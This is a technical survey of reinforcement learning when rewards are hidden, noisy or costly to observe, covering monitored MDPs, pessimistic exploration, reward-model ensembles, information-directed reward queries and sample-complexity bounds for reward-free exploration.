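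Optimism would then cause trouble with a permanently hidden reward, because $n_e$ would stay at zero and the agent would keep returning to look. So the agent assumes the worst about any environment reward it has never seen. The reward in its model is

$$\tilde R_{\text{opt}} = u + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n} + \Big(\bar R^m + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{n_m}}\Big), \qquad u = \begin{cases} \bar R^e + \beta^e/\sqrt{n_e} & \text{if } n_e > 0, \\ r^e_{\min} & \text{if } n_e = 0, \end{cases}$$

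where $\bar R^m$ and $\bar R^e$ are the average monitor and environment rewards that the agent has seen for this action. Kazemipour and colleagues call an episode in which the agent follows this model an "optimize" episode.

Pessimism alone makes the agent give up too soon. If a monitor shows rewards only 5% of the time, the first visit to the treasure chest produces ⊥ 19 times out of 20, and the agent would then avoid the chest as if it were a snake. To prevent this, the agent spends some episodes looking for rewards it hasn't seen. In these "observe" episodes, it ignores the real rewards and plans with

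$$\tilde R_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\beta^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt n} + \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-b/n} & \text{if } n_e = 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } n_e > 0. \end{cases}$$

The expression $1 - e^{-b/n}$ is an upper confidence limit on the chance that the next try will reveal the reward, after $n$ tries have all failed. Kazemipour and colleagues use a standard bound called KL-UCB, which simplifies to this expression when no try has succeeded. The constant $b$ sets how persistent the agent is. With $b = 3$, the limit is 0.95 after one failure, 0.14 after 20 and 0.03 after 100. An agent facing the 5% monitor would therefore make about 59 failed tries before the limit fell below the true chance, and the probability of that many failures in a row is about 5%.

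The number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, $k$. In the experiments it was $\log_{1.005} k$, or about $200 \ln k$, which is more than $k$ until $k$ reaches about 1,460. Nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes are therefore observe episodes, but only about 13% of the first 14,600 are.

Noisy rewards are harder for the algorithm. After the agent has seen a reward once, the bonus $\beta^e/\sqrt{n_e}$ is the same whether or not it requests the reward again, so the bonus doesn't encourage another request. With the small bonuses in the experiments, the other terms are much too small to offset a request cost of 0.2. Further looks come mainly from observe episodes, in which $\beta^{\text{obs}}/\sqrt n$ keeps directing the agent to pairs it has rarely visited. Most of the test grids have fixed rewards, so a single look at each is enough.

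### How long it takes

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first finite-time guarantee for monitored MDPs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax-optimal at all but

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}\right)$$

time steps. Here $S$ and $A$ are the joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last quantity, $\rho$, is the lowest non-zero chance of seeing an environment reward. Permanently hidden rewards have a chance of zero and don't affect $\rho$, so the bound applies to solvable and unsolvable problems.

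The value of a policy includes the monitor's rewards, so a policy that requests far too many observations counts as falling short. The bound therefore limits how long the agent can keep requesting far too many. The convergence proofs for the reward model and for Directed Exploration-Exploitation give no such limit. However, the bound is much too large to predict training time, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is 10 billion at $\gamma = 0.99$.

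A monitor that works 5% of the time instead of always can make the bound up to 20 times larger. In the proof, $1/\rho$ matters only when it exceeds roughly the number of joint states. Otherwise the transitions take longer to learn than the rewards, and $|S|$ replaces $1/\rho$ in the bound.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $1/\rho$. Kazemipour and colleagues show this with a bandit, using a result that Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004. An agent that sees every reward needs at least about $\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pulls to find an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best of $k$ arms. If each pull reveals its reward only with probability $\rho$, the agent needs $1/\rho$ pulls on average for each observation, and the other pulls teach it nothing about the arms. The minimum is therefore

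$$\frac{k}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to constants. The argument doesn't show that the rest of the bound is tight. In the bandit, $\varepsilon$ enters as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$, so a better algorithm or a better proof might still reduce that factor.

### Results on the grids

Kazemipour and colleagues compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed Exploration-Exploitation over 30 runs per problem. They first tested both on River Swim, the row of six states with a current, and made every reward free to see. Monitored MBIE-EB did much better, which shows that it explores more efficiently even when no reward is hidden.

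The second test was a new grid called Bottleneck, with a snake, gold bars, a treasure chest and several cells whose rewards are always hidden. Its monitor works like the one in the Button grid. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, and turns the monitor off if it starts on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy when the monitor, while on, always revealed all the other rewards, and also when it revealed them only 5% of the time, though much more slowly. Directed Exploration-Exploitation failed in both cases, and with the 5% monitor it kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards until the end.

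With pessimism removed, the agent did as well as the full algorithm when every reward was observable, but it visited the hidden cells endlessly when some were not. With pessimism kept but the observe episodes removed, it did as well as the full algorithm when one look was enough to reveal a reward, but it failed with the 5% monitor because it gave up on rewards that it could have seen.

In the Bottleneck results, the true reward in the hidden cells is −10, exactly what the pessimistic agent assumes, so the minimax-optimal policy is also the best policy. The results therefore don't measure how much reward an agent can lose by being pessimistic. If those cells had been harmless, walking through them, as Directed Exploration-Exploitation does, would have been the right choice.

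Kazemipour and colleagues also compared the algorithms on the 48 combinations of environment and monitor used by Parisi and colleagues. Monitored MBIE-EB performed better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. All 48 are solvable, so this advantage comes from better exploration, not from assuming the worst. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned their own algorithm by hand for each environment but took the other algorithm's settings from the original paper.

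The 30% saving for an agent that knows the monitor in advance also comes from exploring less. This agent can replace the upper limit in the observe formula with the true chance of seeing each reward, so it never searches for a reward that is permanently hidden. It doesn't need to test the monitor's actions, and it learned at similar speeds with a single request and with four experts.

### Neural networks in the plant-watering robot

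Monitored MBIE-EB needs to count visits to every state, which limits it to small problems. The plant-watering robot's grid has eight plants, each with three levels of dryness, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling count more than $10^{21}$ possible states. They use one neural network to predict reward from the environment state and action, and a second to estimate returns. In the first experiment, the robot could pay to see any reward.

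Next, they removed the requests and made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. In both halves, the robot still earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A robot that used a table with a separate entry for each state couldn't solve this problem, because it couldn't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. But the network learned what a dry plant looks like on the left and applied it on the right, and the robot watered the plants in both halves about equally well. Two other robots did worse. One treated unseen rewards as zeros and didn't water the right half at all, and the other skipped unseen rewards and left plants near the walls there dry.

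Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the model generalizes to hidden rewards by dividing its mean squared error on hidden rewards by its mean squared error on visible ones. In the half-visible room, the ratio was 1.004, so the model predicted hidden rewards about as accurately as visible ones.

The same ability caused a failure when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw it. Although the input marked cacti differently from plants, the network predicted that watering them was good, and the robot watered them about as often as the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization. The error ratio rose to about 2 billion, but its size means little because the ratio divides by the model's error on visible rewards, which was almost zero. The reported uncertainty was more than 30,000 times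 larger than the ratio.

In longer runs of the first experiment, the robot's performance also fell after about six million steps, and it started asking to see rewards again. In the half-visible room, its rewards in both halves declined after five to seven million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks lose their ability to learn as training goes on, a known problem in deep reinforcement learning, but they call the evidence preliminary.

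### Caution from many reward models

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted a method from *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021). They trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards, starting each from different random values. The models' predictions tend to be similar for objects like those in the training data and to differ for new ones. In each round of planning, the method draws 10 of the models and improves the policy using the average of the $k$ worst. With $k = 10$ it uses the average of all 10, and with $k = 1$ it uses only the worst model in each draw.

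They tested this in a garden where the left half had plants and cacti, and the right half also had four unfamiliar plants. The input describes each kind of plant by three numbers, each 0 or 1. An ordinary plant is [1, 1, 0] and a cactus is [0, 1, 1]. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind per episode.

| Kind | Single reward model | Average of 10 | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
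| Ordinary plants, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar, [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot never watered the other two unfamiliar kinds, [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1]. With a single model, it watered [1, 0, 0] about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated it as a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. The result varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

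With the most cautious setting, the robot watered [1, 0, 0] about a fifth as often as with a single model. Averaging 10 models, with no extra caution, produced about 85% of that reduction. Using the worst model instead of the average then lowered the watering of [1, 0, 0] from 1.23 to 0.75, and it also made the robot water ordinary plants about 12% less often in both halves. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare the cautious policies with the single model, caution appears to increase the watering of ordinary plants, but that increase comes from averaging many models.

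The experiment also measured only how often the robot watered unfamiliar plants, not whether it earned more by leaving them dry. The left half of this garden had cacti, so the experiment didn't test whether caution would have stopped the robot from watering a cactus if it had never seen one. Caution works only if the models disagree. If all 500 wrongly predicted that watering a cactus was good, planning for the worst of them would still lead the robot to water it.

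### When to assume the worst

Pessimism makes sense when a wrong guess would be disastrous. In the snake-or-treasure example, suppose the agent believes the chest is on the left with probability $p$. Going left is worth $p - 10(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds the 0.1 for the gold only if $p$ is above about 92%. Unless the agent has strong evidence that the chest is on the left, the minimax-optimal choice is also the best on average.

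If an empty box worth 0 replaces the snake on the left, going left is better on average whenever $p$ is above 10%. The minimax-optimal policy still goes up for a certain reward of 0.1, however strong the evidence that going left would give 1.

Another worst-case rule avoids this mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a policy's regret in each possible environment as how far it falls short of the best available policy there. Going up has a regret of 0.9 if the chest is on the left, and going left has a regret of 0.1 if the box is empty, so an agent that minimises its largest possible regret goes left. With the snake, going left could have a regret of 10.1, so the agent goes up, like the minimax-optimal agent. But this rule is harder to plan with, because the worst case differs between policies and a single copy of the problem is no longer enough.

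Assuming the worst works especially badly when large parts of the environment are hidden. In the half-visible room, a minimax-optimal robot would assume a reward of −1 for every step in the right half, even walking. It would stay on the left and leave four of the eight plants dry, although the network learned from the left half how to water them. Monitored MBIE-EB would do the same if it could store the table, because it treats each state separately and can't generalize from plants it has seen to those it hasn't.

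Extrapolation works well when the hidden area contains the same kinds of things as the visible one and the input includes whatever determines the reward. The robot can't check either condition, because its mistakes never produce a penalty it can see. Watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1, so a robot that waters one in every episode keeps losing that amount however long it trains.

The two approaches can be combined by making the penalty for uncertainty depend on the amount of data. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) does this for learning from stored data in which some rewards are missing. Its method estimates rewards from the steps where they were recorded and transitions from all steps, then penalizes each estimate separately according to how much data there was for it. The agent therefore becomes less pessimistic about rewards as more of them are recorded, instead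 of assuming that each reward has the lowest possible value until it has seen that reward.

An agent that can pay to see a reward needs these assumptions only until it pays. In the first plant-watering experiment, a request cost 0.2, so a robot that met a cactus could have learned the penalty by losing 1 for watering it and 0.2 for the request. If the agent can't make requests, the designer can move examples into the visible area. In the garden where the left half had cacti, the 500 models largely agreed about them.

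## Asking an expert only what separates the best candidate policies

An agent in a monitored gridworld has to reach a state before it can see the reward there. If an expert will answer questions about any state or stretch of behaviour, the agent doesn't need to travel and only has to choose its questions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting. The agent never receives a reward signal but can easily practise in its environment. It has to find a good policy with as few questions as possible, and doesn't need an accurate reward function to do so.

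Their example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has only four moves, which leaves two routes worth considering. Both routes collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. The cherry is an unavoidable reward, like those on the path to the fork. An agent that tried to learn all the person's tastes equally well would ask about all four foods.

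### The algorithm

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) starts with a Gaussian process, a belief under which the rewards of any group of states follow a joint normal distribution. States that resemble each other have correlated rewards, so an answer about one also changes the agent's belief about the others. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from its belief and trains a policy for each one. These are the candidate policies. With Gaussian processes, Lindner and colleagues use five.
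2. For each candidate $\pi$, it estimates $f^\pi$, the discounted number of visits that the policy makes to each state. The return is $G(\pi) = f^\pi \cdot r$, where $r$ lists the rewards of all states, so the belief about rewards also gives a belief about each return.
3. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. It asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference.
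5. It updates its belief with the answer.

When the questions run out, the agent trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward function. In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y_q\big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The information gain $I$ is the expected drop in the entropy of the difference after the agent hears the answer $y_q$ to question $q$.

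For normal distributions, both steps reduce to comparing variances. Write $D$ for the difference in return, $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$ for the difference in visits, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the rewards. Then

$$\text{Var}(D) = v^\top \Sigma\, v, \qquad I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(D \mid q)},$$

where $\text{Var}(D \mid q)$ is the variance after the answer. It doesn't depend on what the expert says, so the agent can rank every question in advance. A state that both policies visit equally often has a zero in $v$.

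The agent could instead ask the question that would reveal the most about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues decided against this because the agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy. It might also use questions to distinguish two policies with almost the same return.

### An uncertain reward that both policies share

Suppose two routes pass through a shared state, then one visits a left state and the other a right state. The agent's beliefs about the three rewards are independent, with variances of 100 for the shared state, 4 for the left and 1 for the right. The expert's answers have a noise variance of 1. The shared reward cancels in the difference $D$ between the routes' total rewards, so the variance of $D$ is $4 + 1 = 5$.

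| Question | Variance of $D$ afterwards | Bits about $D$ | Bits about the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the shared state | 5.00 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Reward of the left state | 1.80 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| Reward of the right state | 4.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Total reward of the left route | 4.85 | 0.02 | 3.36 |
| Difference between the two routes | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

An agent that wants to learn the reward function would ask for the left route's total reward or the shared state's reward, but either answer would hardly help it choose a route. The shared state's reward acts as noise in the left route's total. IDRL compares the two routes directly or, if it can ask only about single states, asks about the left state.

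The shared state would be worth asking about if its reward were correlated with the left one. With a correlation of 0.5, the answer would cut the variance of $D$ from 5 to 4.01.

The criterion doesn't account for the difference between the routes' expected rewards. If the agent expected the left route to earn 20 more than the right, every number in the table would be the same, although no plausible answer could change its choice. Step 1 prevents the agent from asking such useless questions, because a reward function drawn from the belief would almost never favour the right route. But a small set of candidates can leave out a good policy. A policy with a 10% chance of being the best is missing from five independent draws 59% of the time, so the agent needs to draw new candidates as it learns.

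### Results and the cost of the candidates

Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with asking random questions and with several methods that choose questions without targeting the difference between policies. One of these maximises information about the reward, and another, expected improvement, searches for rewards higher than any seen so far. A simulated expert answered every question using the true reward function.

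On ten-by-ten grids with random walls and 20 objects, IDRL found better policies than the other methods with a limited number of questions, even though its model of the reward over the whole grid was usually less accurate. The Junction problem shows why looking for the highest reward can fail. The agent enters one of two branches and drifts back and forth along it at random. Every state on one branch is worth 0.8, while the other branch has a best state worth 0.91 but an average of only 0.62. In a driving simulator with a simple reward function, IDRL was only slightly better than a method that maximises information about the reward.

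The gains were clearest in tasks where simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rated short clips of their behaviour. The table gives the regret after 20 questions and the approximate computing time.

| Method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
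| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 | 40 hours |
| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 | 20 hours (Swimmer), 10 hours (Ant) |

IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start of the corridor, and later ones covered clips further along as its policies learned to travel further. The other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. Training the candidate policies only once saved half to three quarters of the time but lost much of IDRL's advantage. IDRL makes sense when the expert's time costs much more than computing.

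Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on eight standard robot simulations, using 1,400 comparisons between clips. Training three candidate policies alongside the main one took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. On average this version learned good policies faster, but the results varied. It was clearly better on Hopper, about level on Walker2d, and worse than random questions on HalfCheetah, the task on which the team had tuned its settings. With only five runs per task, this is weaker evidence than the corridor results.

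### Regret per bit in bandits

IDRL counts only the final policy, so a question costs it nothing in reward. An agent in a bandit earns rewards while it learns and has to weigh information against the reward it gives up. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, combine the two in a ratio. At each step, the agent chooses the action probabilities $\pi$ that minimise

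$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the step and $g(\pi)$ is the expected information about which action is best.

Optimism and posterior sampling take only actions that might be the best, which rules out a query that carries a penalty. Minimizing the information ratio can select an action the agent knows to be inferior if that action provides enough information.

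Russo and Van Roy give an example in which one of 100 arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra arm gives a reward of $1/(2k)$ if arm $k$ is the good one, so it is never the best arm, but pulling it once identifies the best arm. Optimism and posterior sampling try the 100 arms one by one and lose 49.5 in reward on average. Information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once and loses less than 1, because the information ratio is about 0.14 for the extra arm and about 12 for any other.

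The rule can be worked out by hand for a paid query. Let $\Delta_0$ be the expected regret of taking the leading action without a query. Let $e$ be the extra loss from querying, which is the price plus any reward the agent gives up by testing a worse-looking action. If the agent queries with probability $p$ and gains $g$ bits when it does, the ratio is

$$\frac{(\Delta_0 + p\,e)^2}{p\,g}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad p = \frac{\Delta_0}{e},$$

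or at $p = 1$ if $\Delta_0$ exceeds $e$. When several queries are available and $\Delta_0$ is below their extra losses, the agent chooses the one with the lowest $e/g$, the extra loss per bit.

In the trial of one unproven treatment, $\Delta_0$ is 0.045 and $e$ is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$, so the agent queries the first patient with probability 6.4%. That probability rises to 15% after one success and falls to 1% after one failure.

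Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) use a similar mixture of the leading action and the most informative one in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*. The rule needs no tuning, and they prove that its regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every partial monitoring game with finitely many actions. This includes the "hard" games, in which the agent has to take actions it knows to be inferior.

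In this theory, a price per query counts as ordinary regret. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, mention "apple tasting", in which a seller can either taste an apple, which ruins it and costs a fixed amount, or sell it untasted and never learn whether it was rotten.

IDRL's measure of information also comes from this work. Lindner and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the "directed information gain" that Kirschner and colleagues proposed, except that IDRL does not divide regret by it.

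### Prices, horizons and information that pays late

Information-directed sampling takes the query cost into account. As long as $p$ is below 1, the agent's expected extra loss from querying at each step, $p\,e$, equals $\Delta_0$, the amount it expects to lose through ignorance. But the ratio doesn't depend on how many steps remain. In the trial, the agent queries the first patient with probability 6.4% whether 17 patients are waiting or 17 million. With 17 patients, the Bayes-optimal agent never queries. With 200, an agent should make its queries at the start, but information-directed sampling first queries at about the sixteenth patient on average.

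Over a long run, this increases the agent's total loss by a constant factor. Suppose, as in the earlier rough calculation for bandits, that the agent loses about $1/\sqrt m$ per step after $m$ queries. It then queries with probability $1/(c\sqrt m)$, and after $n$ steps it has made about $(3n/2c)^{2/3}$ queries. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, it makes about 383 queries, compared with 184 for an agent that plans for the horizon, and its total loss is about 39% higher.

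IDRL doesn't include a query cost. It ranks questions only by how many bits of information they provide, and stops after a fixed number or when its estimates settle. In the example with two routes, the answer about the left state raises the expected return by about 0.71 per episode if the routes look equally good beforehand, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.71 times the number of episodes left. The agent has the information to make this comparison, but IDRL doesn't use it that way. IDRL also ignores that comparing two long clips takes an expert longer than giving a quick rating. Dividing each question's bits by its cost would be a simple correction.

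Both methods do better than one-step rules when a single answer can't change the decision. In the trial, the knowledge gradient of the first query is zero, even though the query gives 0.16 bits of information about which treatment is better.

Russo and Van Roy show how much this can matter with an example in which one of $d$ components is the good one. The agent can test any group of components at once, or take a sure reward of 1/2 that teaches it nothing. The knowledge gradient assigns value only to tests that could identify the good component immediately, so it checks components one at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average for $d = 1{,}024$. Information-directed sampling halves the remaining candidates with each test, so it needs ten.

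Neither method plans a sequence of queries, though. In the example with two routes, learning the total of the left route leaves the variance of $D$ at 4.85, and then learning the total of the right route lowers it to 1.43, because the shared reward cancels. An agent that scores one question at a time assigns almost no value to the first total. It would prefer any question that cut the variance to 4.7, even if nothing useful could follow it. Planning over beliefs would find the pair, but it would take much more computation.

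### Targeted preference queries

Much recent work uses preference queries, in which a person watches two trajectories and picks the better one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a robot that has already learned from demonstrations. People can't attend to everything while they demonstrate. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from the laptop but forget about its distance from a person.

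The robot sorts the features of the task into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned badly and those that don't matter. It then builds a normal prior over the weights of the features in the reward. The prior keeps what the robot learned about the first group, is flat for the second and keeps the weights of the third close to zero. Next, the robot asks whichever question gives the most information about the weights. Its questions concentrate on the badly learned features because most of the uncertainty is about them.

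Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, with a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and a cup of coffee near a laptop. In each of the 20 test cases, the demonstrations taught one or two features badly. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Compared with standard preference learning, which keeps the misleading belief from the demonstrations, the new prior scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one case. The advantage shrank when the robot misidentified which features the demonstrations had taught well.

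They also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, who answered ten questions per task, the new prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination did best. Explanations also lowered participants' reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. They gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify those features itself.

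In simulations where only one feature was badly taught, the score with explanations rose at first and later declined, because people who attend to one feature reveal nothing about how to weigh it against the others.

This method targets uncertain features rather than uncertain choices between policies, as IDRL does. Merker and colleagues' robot may therefore ask about a feature that varies only among trajectories that are bad for other reasons, which IDRL would tend not to do. The 2026 paper *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also measures information about the reward model's parameters, and makes this practical for neural networks.

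IDRL assumes that the agent can practise freely, which is not true for devices that people wear. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider robots whose effect on a person's body is unknown until the person tries a setting. At two minutes per trial, 200 questions would take more than six hours. Their method learns to predict both the physical outcome of a setting and the person's preference. It simulates the possible results of each trial and picks the trial that should most reduce its uncertainty about the settings whose ranking is still in doubt. With 30 simulated users, it learned preferences from fewer trials than methods that maximise only information about the reward.

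Other researchers use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with randomised exploration and infrequent updates to reduce the work people have to do. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies it to pairs of answers from a language model, and gives the first guarantee for this problem in which the number of labels depends on how hard the particular case is.

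## How many reward queries are needed when exploration is free

An agent that can practise freely and question an expert has one budget for steps in its environment and another for questions. Information Directed Reward Learning reduced the number of questions in experiments, but it came without a proof of how many it needs. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves upper bounds on both the steps and the questions its agent needs. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It then asks a person about a few of the state-action pairs it has visited, and computes a policy from the answers without taking another step.

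An agent can take far more steps than it asks questions about reward. Kong and Yang cite experiments in which an agent took about a million steps but asked only 100 to 1,000 questions.

### Yes-or-no answers from an unreliable person

In Kong and Yang's model, every reward is 1 for a good action or 0 for a bad one. The person judges, for example, whether a robot landed a backflip. Asked about a pair $z = (s,a)$, the person answers "good" with probability $f^*(z)$, and a repeated question gets a fresh, independent answer. The true reward is 1 if $f^*(z)$ is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The proof rests on three assumptions:

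- The agent knows a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that contains $f^*$. For instance, each pair might have $d$ known features, with $f^*$ depending on a weighted sum of them.
- There is a margin $\Delta > 0$ such that $f^*(z)$ is always more than $\Delta$ away from 1/2. If the person is right at least 80% of the time on every pair, $\Delta$ is about 0.3.
- The transitions either fit in a table or are linear in known features that are never negative.

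With high probability, the agent then finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H \dim(\mathcal F)^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

questions, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The complexity $\dim(\mathcal F)$ is the larger of two measures. The eluder dimension reflects how many pairs in a row can each still surprise an agent that knows the answers for the earlier ones. The Kolmogorov dimension reflects how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows with the precision. With $d$ features, $\dim(\mathcal F)$ is about $d$. If every pair in a table has its own unrelated value, it is about the number of pairs.

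The target accuracy $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the bound. By contrast, according to Kong and Yang, a standard algorithm must see at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rewards, times the square of the complexity of the rewards or the transitions, whichever is larger.

### Exploring before anyone names the reward

The first phase uses reward-free exploration, which *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defined as a separate problem. The agent explores without a reward function, then must use the data it already has to compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any reward function it is given, even the worst case.

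For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm gives the agent an invented reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that reach it as often as possible. To collect its data, the agent follows one of these policies, chosen at random, in each episode. It can ignore states that are nearly unreachable under every policy, because their rewards barely affect any policy's return. In all other states, no policy takes any action more than $2SAH$ times as often as it appears in the exploration data, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With enough of this data, the agent can estimate the return of every policy under every reward function to within $\varepsilon$.

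An agent learning for one known reward needs a number of episodes proportional to $S$. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs a number proportional to $S^2$. To see why, suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely final states, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If a reward function fixed in advance gives 50 of those states a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the agent's estimate of the action's value is typically off by 0.005. Someone who chooses the reward afterwards can assign the 1s to exactly the states that came up more often than expected. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, which makes the estimate about 0.04 too high. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes more than 60 times as many tries.

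A person's judgement of good and bad doesn't depend on the agent's sampling errors, so an agent that learns from a person can avoid this extra requirement. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studies this easier case, with a limited number of reward functions that are independent of the data. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) assumes the agent knows all $M$ reward functions while it explores. The next table compares these bounds with two others, one by Ridel and Cohen and one by Pierre Ménard and colleagues (2021). It leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the dependence on $M$. The last column evaluates each formula for 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the highest possible return is 5.

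| Reward functions | Result | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, revealed afterwards | Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^7S^4A/\varepsilon$ | 31 billion |
| Any, revealed afterwards | Ménard and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 million |
| A limited set, revealed afterwards | Li and colleagues | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$ | 400 billion |
| A limited set, revealed afterwards | Ridel and Cohen | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ | 3 million |
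| $M$ functions, known from the start | Chen and Zhang | $H^3SA\log M/\varepsilon^2$ | $0.5 \log M$ million |

The second terms matter. In the example, the first term in the bound from Li and colleagues is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one eight-millionth. Ridel and Cohen shrank the second term. Their lower bound for arbitrary rewards is of order $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the Ménard bound is the best possible up to logarithms.

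An agent with several tasks can explore once for all of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that this takes less exploration than learning each task from scratch once there are more than roughly $S$ tasks. Chen and Zhang's agent learns its tasks together, so 1,000 tasks take about ten times as much exploration as two. But it has to know the rewards as it explores, so it can't be used when a person has yet to specify them.

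### Why a few labels are enough

After exploring, Kong and Yang's agent has a pool of visited pairs for each step of the episode. It builds its list of questions one at a time. For each pair $z$ in the pool, it computes

$$b(z) = \sup_{f, f'} |f(z) - f'(z)|,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ range over functions in $\mathcal F$ that nearly agree on all the pairs already listed. It adds the pair with the highest $b(z)$, the one on which functions that match so far can still differ most. None of this requires any answers, so the person can receive the whole list at once. The agent then fits a function to the answers by least squares and sets each reward to 1 or 0 according to whether the fitted value is above 1/2.

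Kong and Yang prove that the values of $b$ for the first $N$ questions add up to at most about $\dim(\mathcal F)\sqrt N$. The agent always asks about the pair with the highest remaining value, so after $N$ questions no pair in the pool has a value above about $\dim(\mathcal F)/\sqrt N$. Once $N$ reaches the order of $\dim(\mathcal F)^2/\Delta^2$, the remaining error is smaller than the margin, so every fitted value is on the correct side of 1/2 and the agent knows the reward of every pair in the pool exactly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore requires more exploration but no more labels.

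These labels are sufficient because the agent has explored the transitions well. In a tabular problem, it can be wrong only about the rewards of state-action pairs it has never visited, and after enough exploration no policy reaches those pairs often enough to matter. The agent also knows approximately where each action leads, so it can compute a good policy from stored data. When features replace the table, most states will never appear in the pool. But if no feature is negative, each state behaves like a mixture of a few hidden groups, and the agent only has to cover the groups.

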